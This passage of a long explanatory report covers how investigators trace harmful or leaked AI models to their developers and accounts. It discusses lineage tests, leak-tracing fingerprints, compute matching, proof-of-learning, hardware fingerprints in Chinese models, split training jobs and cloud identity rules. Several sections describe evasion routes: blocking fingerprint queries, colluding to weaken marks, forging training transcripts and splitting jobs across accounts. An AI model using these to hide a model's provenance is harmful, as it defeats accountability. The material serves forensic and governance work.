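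Courts don't set a single error rate for evidence of this kind. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. To meet that standard without other evidence, a match from the 2,000-model search would need a false-match rate below about 1 in 2,100. Criminal courts require much more certainty and generally avoid putting a number on it. If a prosecutor wanted the match alone to be 99 per cent reliable, the rate would have to be about 1 in 210,000.

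Showing that a test is that accurate takes many comparisons. If a test makes no false matches in n independent comparisons, its true false-match rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. ModelDNA made no false matches in 107 comparisons, so its true rate could be nearly 3 per cent. Showing a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 comparisons without a false match, and 1 in 210,000 would take more than 600,000. Many comparisons also involve the same few models, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) allows for this kind of uncertainty in a test for hidden marks. The test produced no false positives on three unmarked models, but it still counts a model as a match only if at least 22 of 100 answers contain the mark.

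Tests with exact p-values avoid most of this difficulty. With a threshold of 10^-8, the chance of any false match among 2,000 models is at most 1 in 50,000. A mislabelled file or an inaccurate training record would then be a more likely cause of error than chance. But the training-order test requires records from the developer of every candidate. Zhu and colleagues' exact test requires only the weights, so it is better suited to searching published models, provided that nobody has reordered the suspect model's hidden values.

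Investigators may also accept a short list instead of a single name. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly tests whether the closest remaining candidate is unusually close to the suspect model. If it is, the method adds that candidate to the list and tests the rest. In tests with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the list included both ancestors 96 per cent of the time and had 2.1 names on average. The method guarantees a limit on the chance of leaving out a true ancestor, but not on the chance of including an unrelated model. It therefore suits an early stage of an investigation, when a wrong name leads only to some extra checking.

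### Finding out who leaked a model

When a private model leaks, investigators need to know which authorised copy the leak came from.

In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. As far as is publicly known, the approved researchers all received the same files, so a lineage test could show that a copy was LLaMA but not which researcher it came from.

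A model called Miqu-70B appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old Mistral model. He said the leaked version carried a watermark and that Mistral had built the model from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed the connection with Llama 2. Their test gave a probability too small for the computer to represent, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for two unrelated models of the same size. This result supports Mensch's account of the model's origin but doesn't show who leaked it, and his statement didn't explain how Mistral had identified the customer.

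A developer can prepare for a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the model. *ZK-Trace* (2026) distinguishes between proving who owns a model and identifying who received a particular copy. A mark shared by all copies can prove ownership, but identifying the recipient requires a different mark in each copy.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a model to give sensible but uncommon answers to secret questions. Each question and its answer form a mark. If 20 customers each receive a copy with its own set of marks, the developer can ask a leaked copy all the questions and see which customer's set gets the expected answers.

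An unmarked model may give some of these answers by chance. Nasery and colleagues choose each answer at random from k possibilities, so an unmarked model has at most a 1 in k chance of guessing it. If a copy has M marks and the developer requires more than m correct answers, the false-match rate is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With 100 marks, three possible answers to each, and a requirement of more than 70 correct, the chance of a false match is at most about 2 in a trillion. That is far below any rate shown in trials of lineage tests, but it holds only if the developer chose the answers at random and kept them secret.

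Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 marks into an 8-billion-weight model with little loss of quality. The marks survived ordinary fine-tuning better than earlier kinds did. Having many marks is useful because each may work only once. Whoever runs the leaked copy can see the question that checks for a mark and then block it.

Recipients can also compare or combine their copies to weaken the marks. *BlackCATT* (2026) describes standard marks as inherently vulnerable to this and proposes marks that can still identify the participants when many parties train a model jointly. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead designs the copies so that any combination of them stops working, which discourages collusion but doesn't identify anyone. Nasery and colleagues show that using many marks also helps, because more of them are likely to survive.

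A mark identifies which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. If Mistral's watermark pointed to a customer, someone still had to find the employee responsible, presumably from the customer's own records. An intruder could also have stolen the copy from the customer, or from the developer if it had kept a duplicate. Marks only help if the developer adds them before handing over the copies. Otherwise, it has to rely on logs of who read the weights.

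### How later changes weaken the evidence

The more someone changes a model, the weaker the evidence of its parent that a test can find. Code Llama's score of 0.336 was far above those of unrelated models, but only about a third of the scores of lightly changed models. In Thakur and Khoury's tests on very small networks, removing 85 per cent of the weights lowered the score to 0.58, compared with a maximum of 0.20 for unrelated networks. Image generators may be harder to trace after heavy changes. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* reports that its method usually found the parent of a lightly altered model, but rarely the parent of a model heavily fine-tuned for a particular style.

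Changes that hide a model's origin can also damage it. The three Pythia fine-tunes with the weakest results in the training-order test had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. But when Thakur and Khoury altered a small network to lower its lineage score, it reached the range of unrelated networks after losing only 1.5 per cent of its performance. It lost 12 per cent when they pushed the score reliably below that range. Nobody has measured the performance loss for a large language model under the same attack.

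Bin Adil and Aamir note that researchers have defeated several fingerprints that had seemed robust, so they use four kinds of evidence and report each separately. If direct comparisons show no match, but a measure unaffected by reordering the weights shows a strong one, the disagreement suggests that someone has tried to disguise the model.

A weights test cannot identify the source of a model that was distilled into fresh weights. But distilling a vendor's private model requires sending it a large number of requests, which the vendor's usage records connect to an account.

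## Linking a model to the training job that produced it

Investigators can use a lineage test to identify the published model Reed started from, but not which of the many people who downloaded that model did the fine-tuning. To find that person, they have to connect the altered weights to a particular training job, and that job to an account. If someone trained the model from scratch, there is no parent model to identify, and investigators have to start by looking for the job.

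### Ranking the possible links

Four kinds of evidence can connect a model to an account's training job. In rough order of strength, they are:

1. **The same file in the account's storage.** Suppose a stored file has the same hash as the harmful model, and the provider's records date it to March 2025, 15 months before anyone published the weights. The account then held the model when almost nobody else could have. The holder might have received it from a colleague or stolen it, but investigators would have very few people to consider. A copy dated after publication proves almost nothing, since thousands of people may have downloaded one.
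2. **Intermediate checkpoints.** Reed published only his final weights. If an account holds earlier versions, each a little closer to the published model, its owner has files that no downloader could get. Checkpoints are useful even if Reed changed the final file's format, which would change its hash. Once a model has been public for months, they can be better evidence than an undated copy of the final file.
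3. **A training transcript from outside the account.** Investigators might find the data order, settings and checkpoints on a suspect's laptop. If repeating the training from this transcript reproduces the model, they know how someone made it, but not on whose machines.
4. **Agreement in date, scale and hardware.** The account rented enough chips of the right type at a possible time. Other accounts may have done the same.

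Reed deleted his files, so investigators would probably have only the fourth kind of evidence. The size of the job mainly determines how far that evidence narrows the search.

### Matching the amount of computation

Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (another word for a weight) and each token of training text, two to produce the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore

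C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To convert this into time, investigators divide by the speed that the chips actually reach. The table compares two jobs on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Job | Training tokens | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 7 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | About 58,000 chip-hours, or nine and a half days on 256 chips |
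| Fine-tuning the same model | 50 million | 2.1 × 10^18 | About an hour and a half on one chip |

Few accounts rent 256 chips for nine and a half days, so usage records could narrow a provider's customer list to a handful of names. Investigators would also have to consider other combinations of chips and time, because 1,024 chips could do the same work in under two and a half days.

They can count the parameters in the file, but they would have to estimate the chips' speed and the number of training tokens, which the file doesn't contain. If their estimates run from 1 to 4 trillion tokens and from 3 to 5 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, the job took between 23,000 and 156,000 chip-hours. Abandoned attempts and smaller experiments would add to the chip-hours billed. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, as many large ones do, N should count only the parameters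 in use.

Unemployment Labs' November 2026 study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, applies this formula to real models. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, it gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which is consistent with the 2,048 the developer disclosed. Estimates for other models are much less certain. For Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the best estimate is 2,000 to 3,000 chips over two to three months, with a possible range of 1,000 to 8,000. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, reports about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 from the same study.

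A fine-tuned model is far harder to match to the job that produced it. The fine-tuning job in the table needs one 40,000th of the computation for the original training, or about an hour and a half on one chip, and many customers rent that much. Reed's eight chips could have processed up to about 2.4 billion tokens in ten hours, but he might have used 50 million and left the machine idle for most of the time. The published weights don't show how long he trained, so investigators couldn't limit their search to the 400 accounts in the earlier example that had rented eight chips for ten hours.

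Dates narrow the search a little. Reed must have trained his model after its parent came out and before June 2026, when the weights appeared online. If the model's answers include facts about an event that its parent's answers lack, the earliest possible date is later. This could still leave a year or more, with thousands of short jobs.

### Repeating part of the training

If files survive, investigators can test whether they came from the training run that produced the model. The idea comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. Unlike someone who copied the final weights, the person who trained the model should have a training transcript. The checker repeats the training between some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and sees whether the results agree with the saved weights.

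Suppose Reed had forgotten to delete his storage folder, and investigators found his training examples, his program and ten checkpoints saved an hour apart. They would load the fourth checkpoint, train on the same examples in the same order for an hour, and compare the result with the fifth.

The two sets of weights won't be identical, because tiny differences in how chips carry out calculations build up during training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore use a measure that compares the disagreement with the distance the weights moved:

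error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖).

Here Wᵢ₋₁ is the starting checkpoint, Wᵢ is the next saved one, and Ŵᵢ is the result of repeating the training between them. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.3 units apart, the error is 0.03. If Wᵢ were a fake, 10 units from the starting checkpoint in an unrelated direction, the error would be about 1.4. The checker has to choose a limit between such values, and a stricter limit rejects more genuine transcripts.

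Investigators could repeat all ten hours of a job as small as Reed's, but they would have to sample the 58,000-hour job. If its transcript has 1,000 segments and a forger invented 100 of them, repeating 20 segments at random would catch at least one fake about 88 per cent of the time. This would use 2 per cent of the original computation, or nearly 1,200 chip-hours. The same sample would be much less likely to catch a forger who had invented only a few segments.

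### Checking what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues developed a cheaper test that can cover every segment. Like Kuditipudi and colleagues' 2025 data-order test, which needs no checkpoints, it relies on the tendency of models to memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d.

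Loss is the model's prediction error. If the average loss on unseen text is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, M is 0.2. When the transcript is genuine, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then slowly fall as the model forgets d. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, a small language model, and in models from the Pythia family. It was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

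The same measurements can reveal that a developer skipped some of the data it claims to have used. The checker finds the value of M's jump that 10 per cent of unseen examples fall below, then calculates the percentage of claimed training examples in a segment that fall below the same value. If the model trained on all of them, this percentage should be much lower than 10 per cent. If it is 2 per cent, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20 per cent, of that segment.

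Choi and colleagues report that their checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the original computation. For the job on 256 chips, that would take about three hours on the same machines. The developer has to fix the data order and the random choices before training and save a record of them, but can otherwise train as usual. The checker needs to see the data and the weights, which a company may be reluctant to share.

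Researchers found weaknesses in the original proof-of-learning method soon after it appeared. A forger can choose starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or create training data that pushes the weights in a convenient direction. In the crudest version, the forger claims that training began with the finished weights. Choi and colleagues respond by having the developer commit in advance to a random seed, a number from which a computer generates the starting weights and the order of the data. A forger can't choose either to fit a false training history. Choi and colleagues report that their tests catch every published attack on proof-of-learning that works at a large scale, but they say the tests are "not provably robust" and that someone may find new attacks.

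A more serious problem for criminal investigations is that people with something to hide won't make these commitments. Reed had no reason to save a transcript, let alone register a seed. Investigators who found his folder could still use the repeated-training and memorization tests, but with weaker protection against forgery. That may matter little if nobody had a motive to forge the folder's contents.

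Transcripts may be more useful for clearing innocent customers. Suppose usage records narrow the search to three companies that could have run a 58,000-hour job, and two of them use transcripts to show that their chips were training other models at the time. The third would then be the only candidate, provided that the search covered every relevant provider. Each transcript would also have to account for nearly all the computation its company rented, since a large gap could hide another job.

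However, a transcript can't prove that a company didn't use a few harmful examples. Choi and colleagues accept that a check that uses little computation will almost certainly miss a small change to the data. A developer could train on a billion documents, including a hundred about making weapons, and leave those hundred out of the transcript.

### Snapshots saved by the chips

Shavit proposes having the chips save some evidence themselves, so that it no longer depends entirely on the developer. His 2023 design is meant to help governments check that nobody is breaking rules on large training jobs, and it has three parts:

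- The chips' firmware (their built-in software) occasionally saves a copy of the weights in memory, or a hash of them. Each chip may hold only part of a large model.
- The developer keeps a transcript of every training job.
- Governments track the sale of specialised chips, so that nobody can build up a large hidden supply.

An inspector would take a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript that explains each snapshot. The two sides would then check whether repeating the training could have produced the weights in the snapshot. If the developer had no acceptable transcript, the inspector would know that the chip had done unexplained work.

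A snapshot of the weights on a chip would supply the missing link between a model and a machine. Usage records show which account was renting a chip at a given time, and a snapshot from that time would show what the chip was training. Investigators could compare a full snapshot with the harmful model in much the same way as they compare a model with its parent. A hash would be much less helpful on its own. It wouldn't match the finished model, because the weights would have kept changing after the chip saved it, and investigators would need the developer's transcript to interpret it.

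Random inspection works much better for large jobs. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 100 of them. They have about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one chip used in a 256-chip job, but only about 8 per cent for Reed's eight-chip job. Investigators who already suspected Reed's account could check the chips he used directly, if the snapshots still existed. Shavit's inspections are meant to reveal jobs from the previous few months, but the investigators in the worked timeline arrive 640 days after the training.

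Shavit says the design doesn't cover small jobs, which people can often run on consumer graphics chips, and he considers monitoring citizens' own computers unacceptable. By 2023, developers had also bought hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, many without the necessary security features. Once a model exists, people can copy it without leaving a trace in this system. He presents the design as a set of research problems to solve, so investigators can't yet count on finding such snapshots.

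### Traces of the chips in the weights

A published model can retain evidence of the hardware used to produce it, even if nobody planned to save any. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. The models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported one.

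The signal comes from the random numbers a model starts with. PyTorch, a widely used program for building models, generates them from a seed. The chip divides this work among many small processes called threads, each of which fills positions at regular intervals in a table of weights. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that a large table uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processing units. The relevant versions of Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, have 132 units. The B200 and B300 versions of Blackwell have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

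In slightly simplified terms, the first thread on a Hopper chip puts its first number in position 1 and its second in position 270,337, because there are 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads. On a B200, the second number goes in position 303,105. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement of numbers on each type of chip.

Training changes most of a model's starting weights, but some hardly move. A model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and if a token never appears in the training data, its row can stay almost unchanged. Other weights keep a faint statistical connection to their starting values. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and arrangements for the one that best reproduced these traces. It then tested that combination on weights it hadn't used in the search.

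The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. In a search that large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, but the strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. In a direct check that Antipov describes, a B300 chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those rows were identical in every bit. An H100, which is a Hopper chip, couldn't reproduce them. A GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows in Kimi K3.

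The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. By the same reasoning as for lineage tests, 24 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the bit-for-bit match is therefore better evidence than the method's overall record.

### Other explanations and the developers' replies

Chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD could also have produced this arrangement of numbers, because a customer can configure AMD's MI300X to use 148 or 152 processing units. Nvidia and AMD chips round a particular calculation slightly differently, so Unemployment Labs checked 377 weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash where the results should differ. Nvidia's result matched 363 of them, and AMD's matched none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models. AMD seems unlikely for those too, because a company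 would have had to set up its chips in an unusual way for no obvious reason, and the MI300X needs a licence for export to China.

A company could also have created the starting weights on one type of chip and trained the model on another, since creating them takes very little time compared with the months of training that follow. A company that uses thousands of chips for training would probably create the starting weights on the same machines, but the weights can't prove that it did. Owen points out that the news site TechCrunch described the models as trained on the restricted chips, a stronger claim than the study makes.

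Moonshot had already faced accusations about its chips. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. On 10 November, two days before the study came out, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) covered a Bloomberg report on documents for a deal to rent 32 servers. Moonshot disputed the documents.

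Even if the documents are genuine, that deal is a poor match for Kimi K3. The model's starting weights fit a chip with 152 processing units, and the B300 has 148. If each server held eight chips, as is common, Moonshot would have had 256 chips, while the best estimate for K3 is 2,000 to 3,000. Kratsios's claim about GB300s fits the weights better. The rented servers could have been for something else. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, consists mostly of older weights from Hopper chips but has a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

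A rental agreement can identify a customer, a provider and a set of machines without showing which model they trained. The fingerprint gives information about the model's origin but doesn't identify the customer, provider or location. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in other countries, often in Southeast Asia, and use them remotely, as China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes. The study therefore doesn't establish that anyone smuggled chips into China or broke export law.

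Investigators could use the fingerprint to rule out accounts that had rented only the wrong type of chip. It can't distinguish between Hopper chips, since the H100, H200 and H800 all leave the same pattern. The seed might be more useful, because finding a training program with the same seed in a customer's storage could connect that program to the model. A match would mean little if the seed was a popular choice such as 42, but matching a long random number would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

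The fingerprint can easily mislead when a model is fine-tuned. Reed began with someone else's finished weights, so any surviving starting values in his model come from the parent model. They would point to the chips that the parent's developer used years earlier, not to the machine Reed rented. Only weights that Reed added himself could carry a trace of that machine, as the small newer part of Kimi K2.7-Code appears to carry a trace of Moonshot's hardware.

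### Jobs split between accounts

The chip-hour calculation assumes that one account ran the whole job. A developer can avoid an obvious match by splitting the job up, much as money launderers split a large payment into small ones that banks don't have to report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes two ways to split a job, and also considers customers who disguise training as other work.

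In a sequential split, one account trains for a while, saves a checkpoint, and passes it to the next account. If ten accounts shared the job's 58,000 chip-hours equally, each would use 256 chips for just under 23 hours. Investigators looking for an account with nine days of heavy use would find none. A sequential split is the easier kind to carry out because the training hardly changes.

Each handover creates evidence, though. A checkpoint of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up at least 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and usually more if it includes everything the training program needs to continue. Roughly that much data would leave one account and arrive in another nine times, perhaps within an hour each time. Traffic measurements could reveal this sequence even if all ten accounts had different names. The developer would also have to remember to delete checkpoints from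 ten places.

In a parallel split, several accounts train copies of the model at the same time on different data and periodically combine their changes. This is difficult over the internet because ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced the communication about 500-fold without losing much performance, but those experiments used models of up to a billion parameters on four servers, far fewer than a leading developer would need. Reducing communication also leaves less traffic for investigators to notice.

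Seferis and Fist conclude that providers could probably detect split jobs under certain conditions. They assume that:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can run the largest training jobs
- those providers check their customers' identities and measure computation, memory use and network traffic
- they report large jobs to each other or to a central authority, which can use customer numbers in place of names
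- a developer wants to finish a new model within about 18 months.

The last assumption means detection doesn't have to be perfect. If a developer has to use such small pieces that training takes three years or more, Seferis and Fist count this as a success, because better models will have appeared by then.

The reporting assumption looks the weakest. Providers share little of what they measure, and a shared system would require cooperation between governments. Customer numbers help only if each provider can tell when two customers are the same person. A developer who used ten stolen identities would appear as ten people, and investigators would have to rely on matching times and traffic.

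The scheme is also meant for the most expensive models. The 58,000-hour job uses less than a thousandth of the 10^26 operations that triggered reporting under the revoked US order, so its developer could stay under that threshold without splitting the job. After an incident, however, investigators know what the finished model looks like, which a provider watching for split jobs does not. They can compare any suspicious checkpoint with it, whatever name is on the account.

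### Private machines and deleted files

If Reed had owned his chips, no provider would have billed him, so investigators would need some other reason to suspect him before they could look for checkpoints on his computer. The fine-tuning job in the table takes an hour and a half on one chip, so a private owner wouldn't need an unusual building or power supply. Training a large model from scratch would be harder to hide, because buying, delivering and powering thousands of chips leaves records. Those records could lead investigators to a data centre, but they would still need files or snapshots to show which model was trained there.

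If Reed deleted his data from a rented machine, investigators might be left with only management and usage records, which would fit thousands of harmless projects as well as they fit his. Encryption would have a similar effect if he kept the only key, although investigators could still look for it on his devices.

A provider could preserve more of the connection between a model and its training job by keeping a hash of every large stored file after the customer deletes the file. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes and doesn't reveal the weights. If Reed uploaded exactly the same file to the public site, investigators could search for its hash and find his account years later. He could defeat the search by changing a single weight before publishing the model, but he would have to know that the provider kept the hashes.

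## From an account to a responsible person

Once investigators find an account, they still need to identify who was using it. Reed's provider could give them the details he entered at signup, but it may have checked only that the email address worked and the payment went through.

### False names, shell companies and resellers

If the name is false, the payment is usually the best lead. Banks generally have to identify their customers, so the bank that issued Reed's card may have a copy of his passport even if the cloud provider never asked for one. Investigators would normally need a separate legal order to get it. A prepaid card may not identify anyone, and a stolen card would identify its owner rather than Reed. If Reed paid in cryptocurrency, investigators would have to follow the payments back to an exchange that had checked his identity.

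Reed could also open the account through a shell company, which exists on paper but does little or no business. Its registration may name only an agent who files documents for hundreds of companies. Investigators need to identify the beneficial owner, the person who owns or controls the company. Under the US rule proposed in January 2024, a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of a company or has substantial control over it. If five people each held 20 per cent, none would meet the ownership test, and the provider would have to work out who had substantial control.

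The US government may not know who owns the company either. The Corporate Transparency Act had required many companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted US companies in March 2025, as the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Key Financial Regulatory Developments* notes. The company's bank may have its own record of the owners.

If Reed rented through a reseller, investigators need the reseller's file on him. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security warns in its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that foreign resellers might not track identity at all. In that case, a legal order to the reseller would produce very little.

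### When someone else used the account

Sometimes the customer's details are accurate but the customer did nothing wrong. Software usually identifies itself to a vendor with a key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can send requests at the customer's expense. Microsoft has sued people over a scheme that used stolen keys.

Sign-in and device history can help distinguish a thief from the customer. Suppose the hospital's attacker used a key belonging to a small accounting firm. For a year, the firm's requests came from two office addresses during working hours. On 12 October, thousands came from a rented machine in another country at three in the morning. That would suggest theft, though an employee could have rented the machine to fake one. A request sent with a key also carries less information about the device than a sign-in through a browser, so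 the history may be limited.

Shared logins cause a similar problem. If twelve employees use one login, the provider sees a single user. The firm might be able to identify the employee responsible from its own network logs, the computers it issued or its work schedules, but this would be much easier if each employee had a separate login.

Checking only the organisation can be of little help, as a case involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic had restricted the model to approved organisations because of its hacking abilities. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using it without permission. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and a guess about the model's online location. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment and had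 no evidence that it went further.

In such a case, the vendor's customer file might correctly name the contractor. But to find the people in the forum, investigators would need the contractor's records of which worker's credentials opened the session, and from which IP addresses and devices. Even those records might identify only the worker who gave the others access.

An employee may use their own login for something the employer never authorised. The employer's work orders, approvals and messages can show what the employee was asked to do. For an AI agent, the equivalent records are its instructions, its permissions and everything it read before it acted. After the Hugging Face intrusion, only OpenAI's files and staff could show who had approved the test and what precautions they had taken.

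### Tracing 24,000 fake accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from Claude. It said they were using the answers to train their own models, a form of distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had gone through services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

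The names on the accounts were of little use, so Anthropic looked for what the accounts had in common. It cited matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. In the DeepSeek case, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic said it used request metadata to trace accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans.

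The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, but it didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. The evidence also varies in strength. Shared payments and timing can link many accounts to one group without identifying the group. A match with a named employee is much more specific, but it doesn't by itself show that the employer approved the work. The volume of exchanges makes a private project by one employee less likely, especially for MiniMax, to which Anthropic attributed more than 13 million.

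Investigators of a large operation can compare thousands of accounts, and one careless sign-in can expose many of them. Reed opened one account and used it for ten hours, so his provider would have far less to compare.

### The US proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department based its proposed rule on two executive orders. Order 13984, of January 2021, required it to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Order 14110, of October 2023, added identity checks by foreign resellers and reports on the training of large AI models. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The emergency here concerns cyberattacks from abroad, which helps explain why the proposal focuses on foreign customers.

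The rule would apply to US companies that rent out computing resources on which customers can run their own software, including free trials and whole physical machines. US resellers would also count as providers. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, note that the definition also covers proxy services and content delivery networks. An attacker might use either as a relay. A vendor that only lets customers send requests to its own model seems to fall outside the definition, because they can't run their own software on its machines.

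Each provider would need a written programme for identifying customers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce text, it would have to:

1. Find out whether each new customer, and everyone who owns or controls it, is a "U.S. person". This includes citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone located in the United States. If all of them are, the remaining duties don't apply.
2. Collect the name, address, contact, payment and internet address details of foreign customers and owners before opening an account.
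3. Check those details against documents, by other methods, or both, until it can reasonably believe that it knows who the customer is.
4. Decide in advance what to do if the checks fail, such as refusing the account, restricting it while the checks continue, or closing it.
5. Keep the records for at least two years, check periodically that the details are still accurate, and require customers to report new owners.

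The first step matters most to a foreign attacker, who could avoid the others by passing as American. The rule would require "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person, but would let the provider choose the method.

A US provider would also have to make sure that its foreign resellers ran similar programmes. If Commerce asked for a copy of a reseller's programme, the provider would have ten days to supply it. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This would help with the reseller gap, although the customer's details might still be in another country, under that country's law.

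Providers would certify their programmes to Commerce every year and report how many foreign customers they hadn't managed to verify. They would also report when foreign customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule's "special measures" would let Commerce restrict service for particular foreign people or countries. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) notes that violations could bring civil and criminal penalties.

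A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. Commerce would consider whether the provider voluntarily gave investigators forensic information, as far as the law allowed. An exempt provider with good logs and a helpful security team might be more useful for tracing than one that had only a passport scan.

### Which checks apply in December 2026

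The proposed rule appears to be dormant, and there is no sign that Commerce ever finalized it. Order 14110 only told Commerce to propose identity checks for cloud providers, though Ansari writes that the order "imposed" them. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of the department's regulatory plans by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, doesn't list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only trade rules, so the omission isn't conclusive.

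The government revoked order 14110 in January 2025, and with it the specific instructions on foreign resellers and on reporting AI training. Order 13984 survived, and a March 2026 presidential notice, available from govinfo, lists it among the measures under the continuing cyber emergency. Commerce could therefore still finish the basic identity checks, but it has lost the clearest authority for the part that would have helped most with resellers.

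A narrower duty took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether they are owned or controlled from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The duty is meant to enforce a new licence requirement for chips in data centres that rent substantial computing power to companies based in those places. The resulting ownership records could help investigators identify the company behind an account.

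The licence requirement applies when total processing performance exceeds 12 million on the government's scale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of those chips. Reed's eight are about 1 per cent of that number and would not trigger the requirement even if he worked for a company in China.

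India has had a broader duty since 2022. Its national cyber-response agency, CERT-In, requires cloud and virtual server providers to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact details, their ownership, the internet addresses assigned to them and their reasons for using the service. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The US proposal leaves out the record of which internet addresses were assigned to which customer, which investigators need when they start with an address in a victim's log.

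In most other cases, US providers decide for themselves what to check. Companies told Commerce in 2021 that providers had no standard set of customer details to collect, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Commerce later said it believed many providers and foreign resellers already collected the information in its proposal, as Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* notes. But collecting a name is much easier than verifying it. Some vendors go further. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for government identity documents before they could use certain advanced models.

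### Objections to checking everyone

Commerce received 21 comments on an early version of its plans in 2021. Most commenters who discussed cost expected it to be substantial. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade body for hosting and cloud companies, later responded to the full proposal. Its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) says that most members are small or medium-sized. A firm with 2,000 customers would find it harder to pay for identity software and annual reports than Amazon would.

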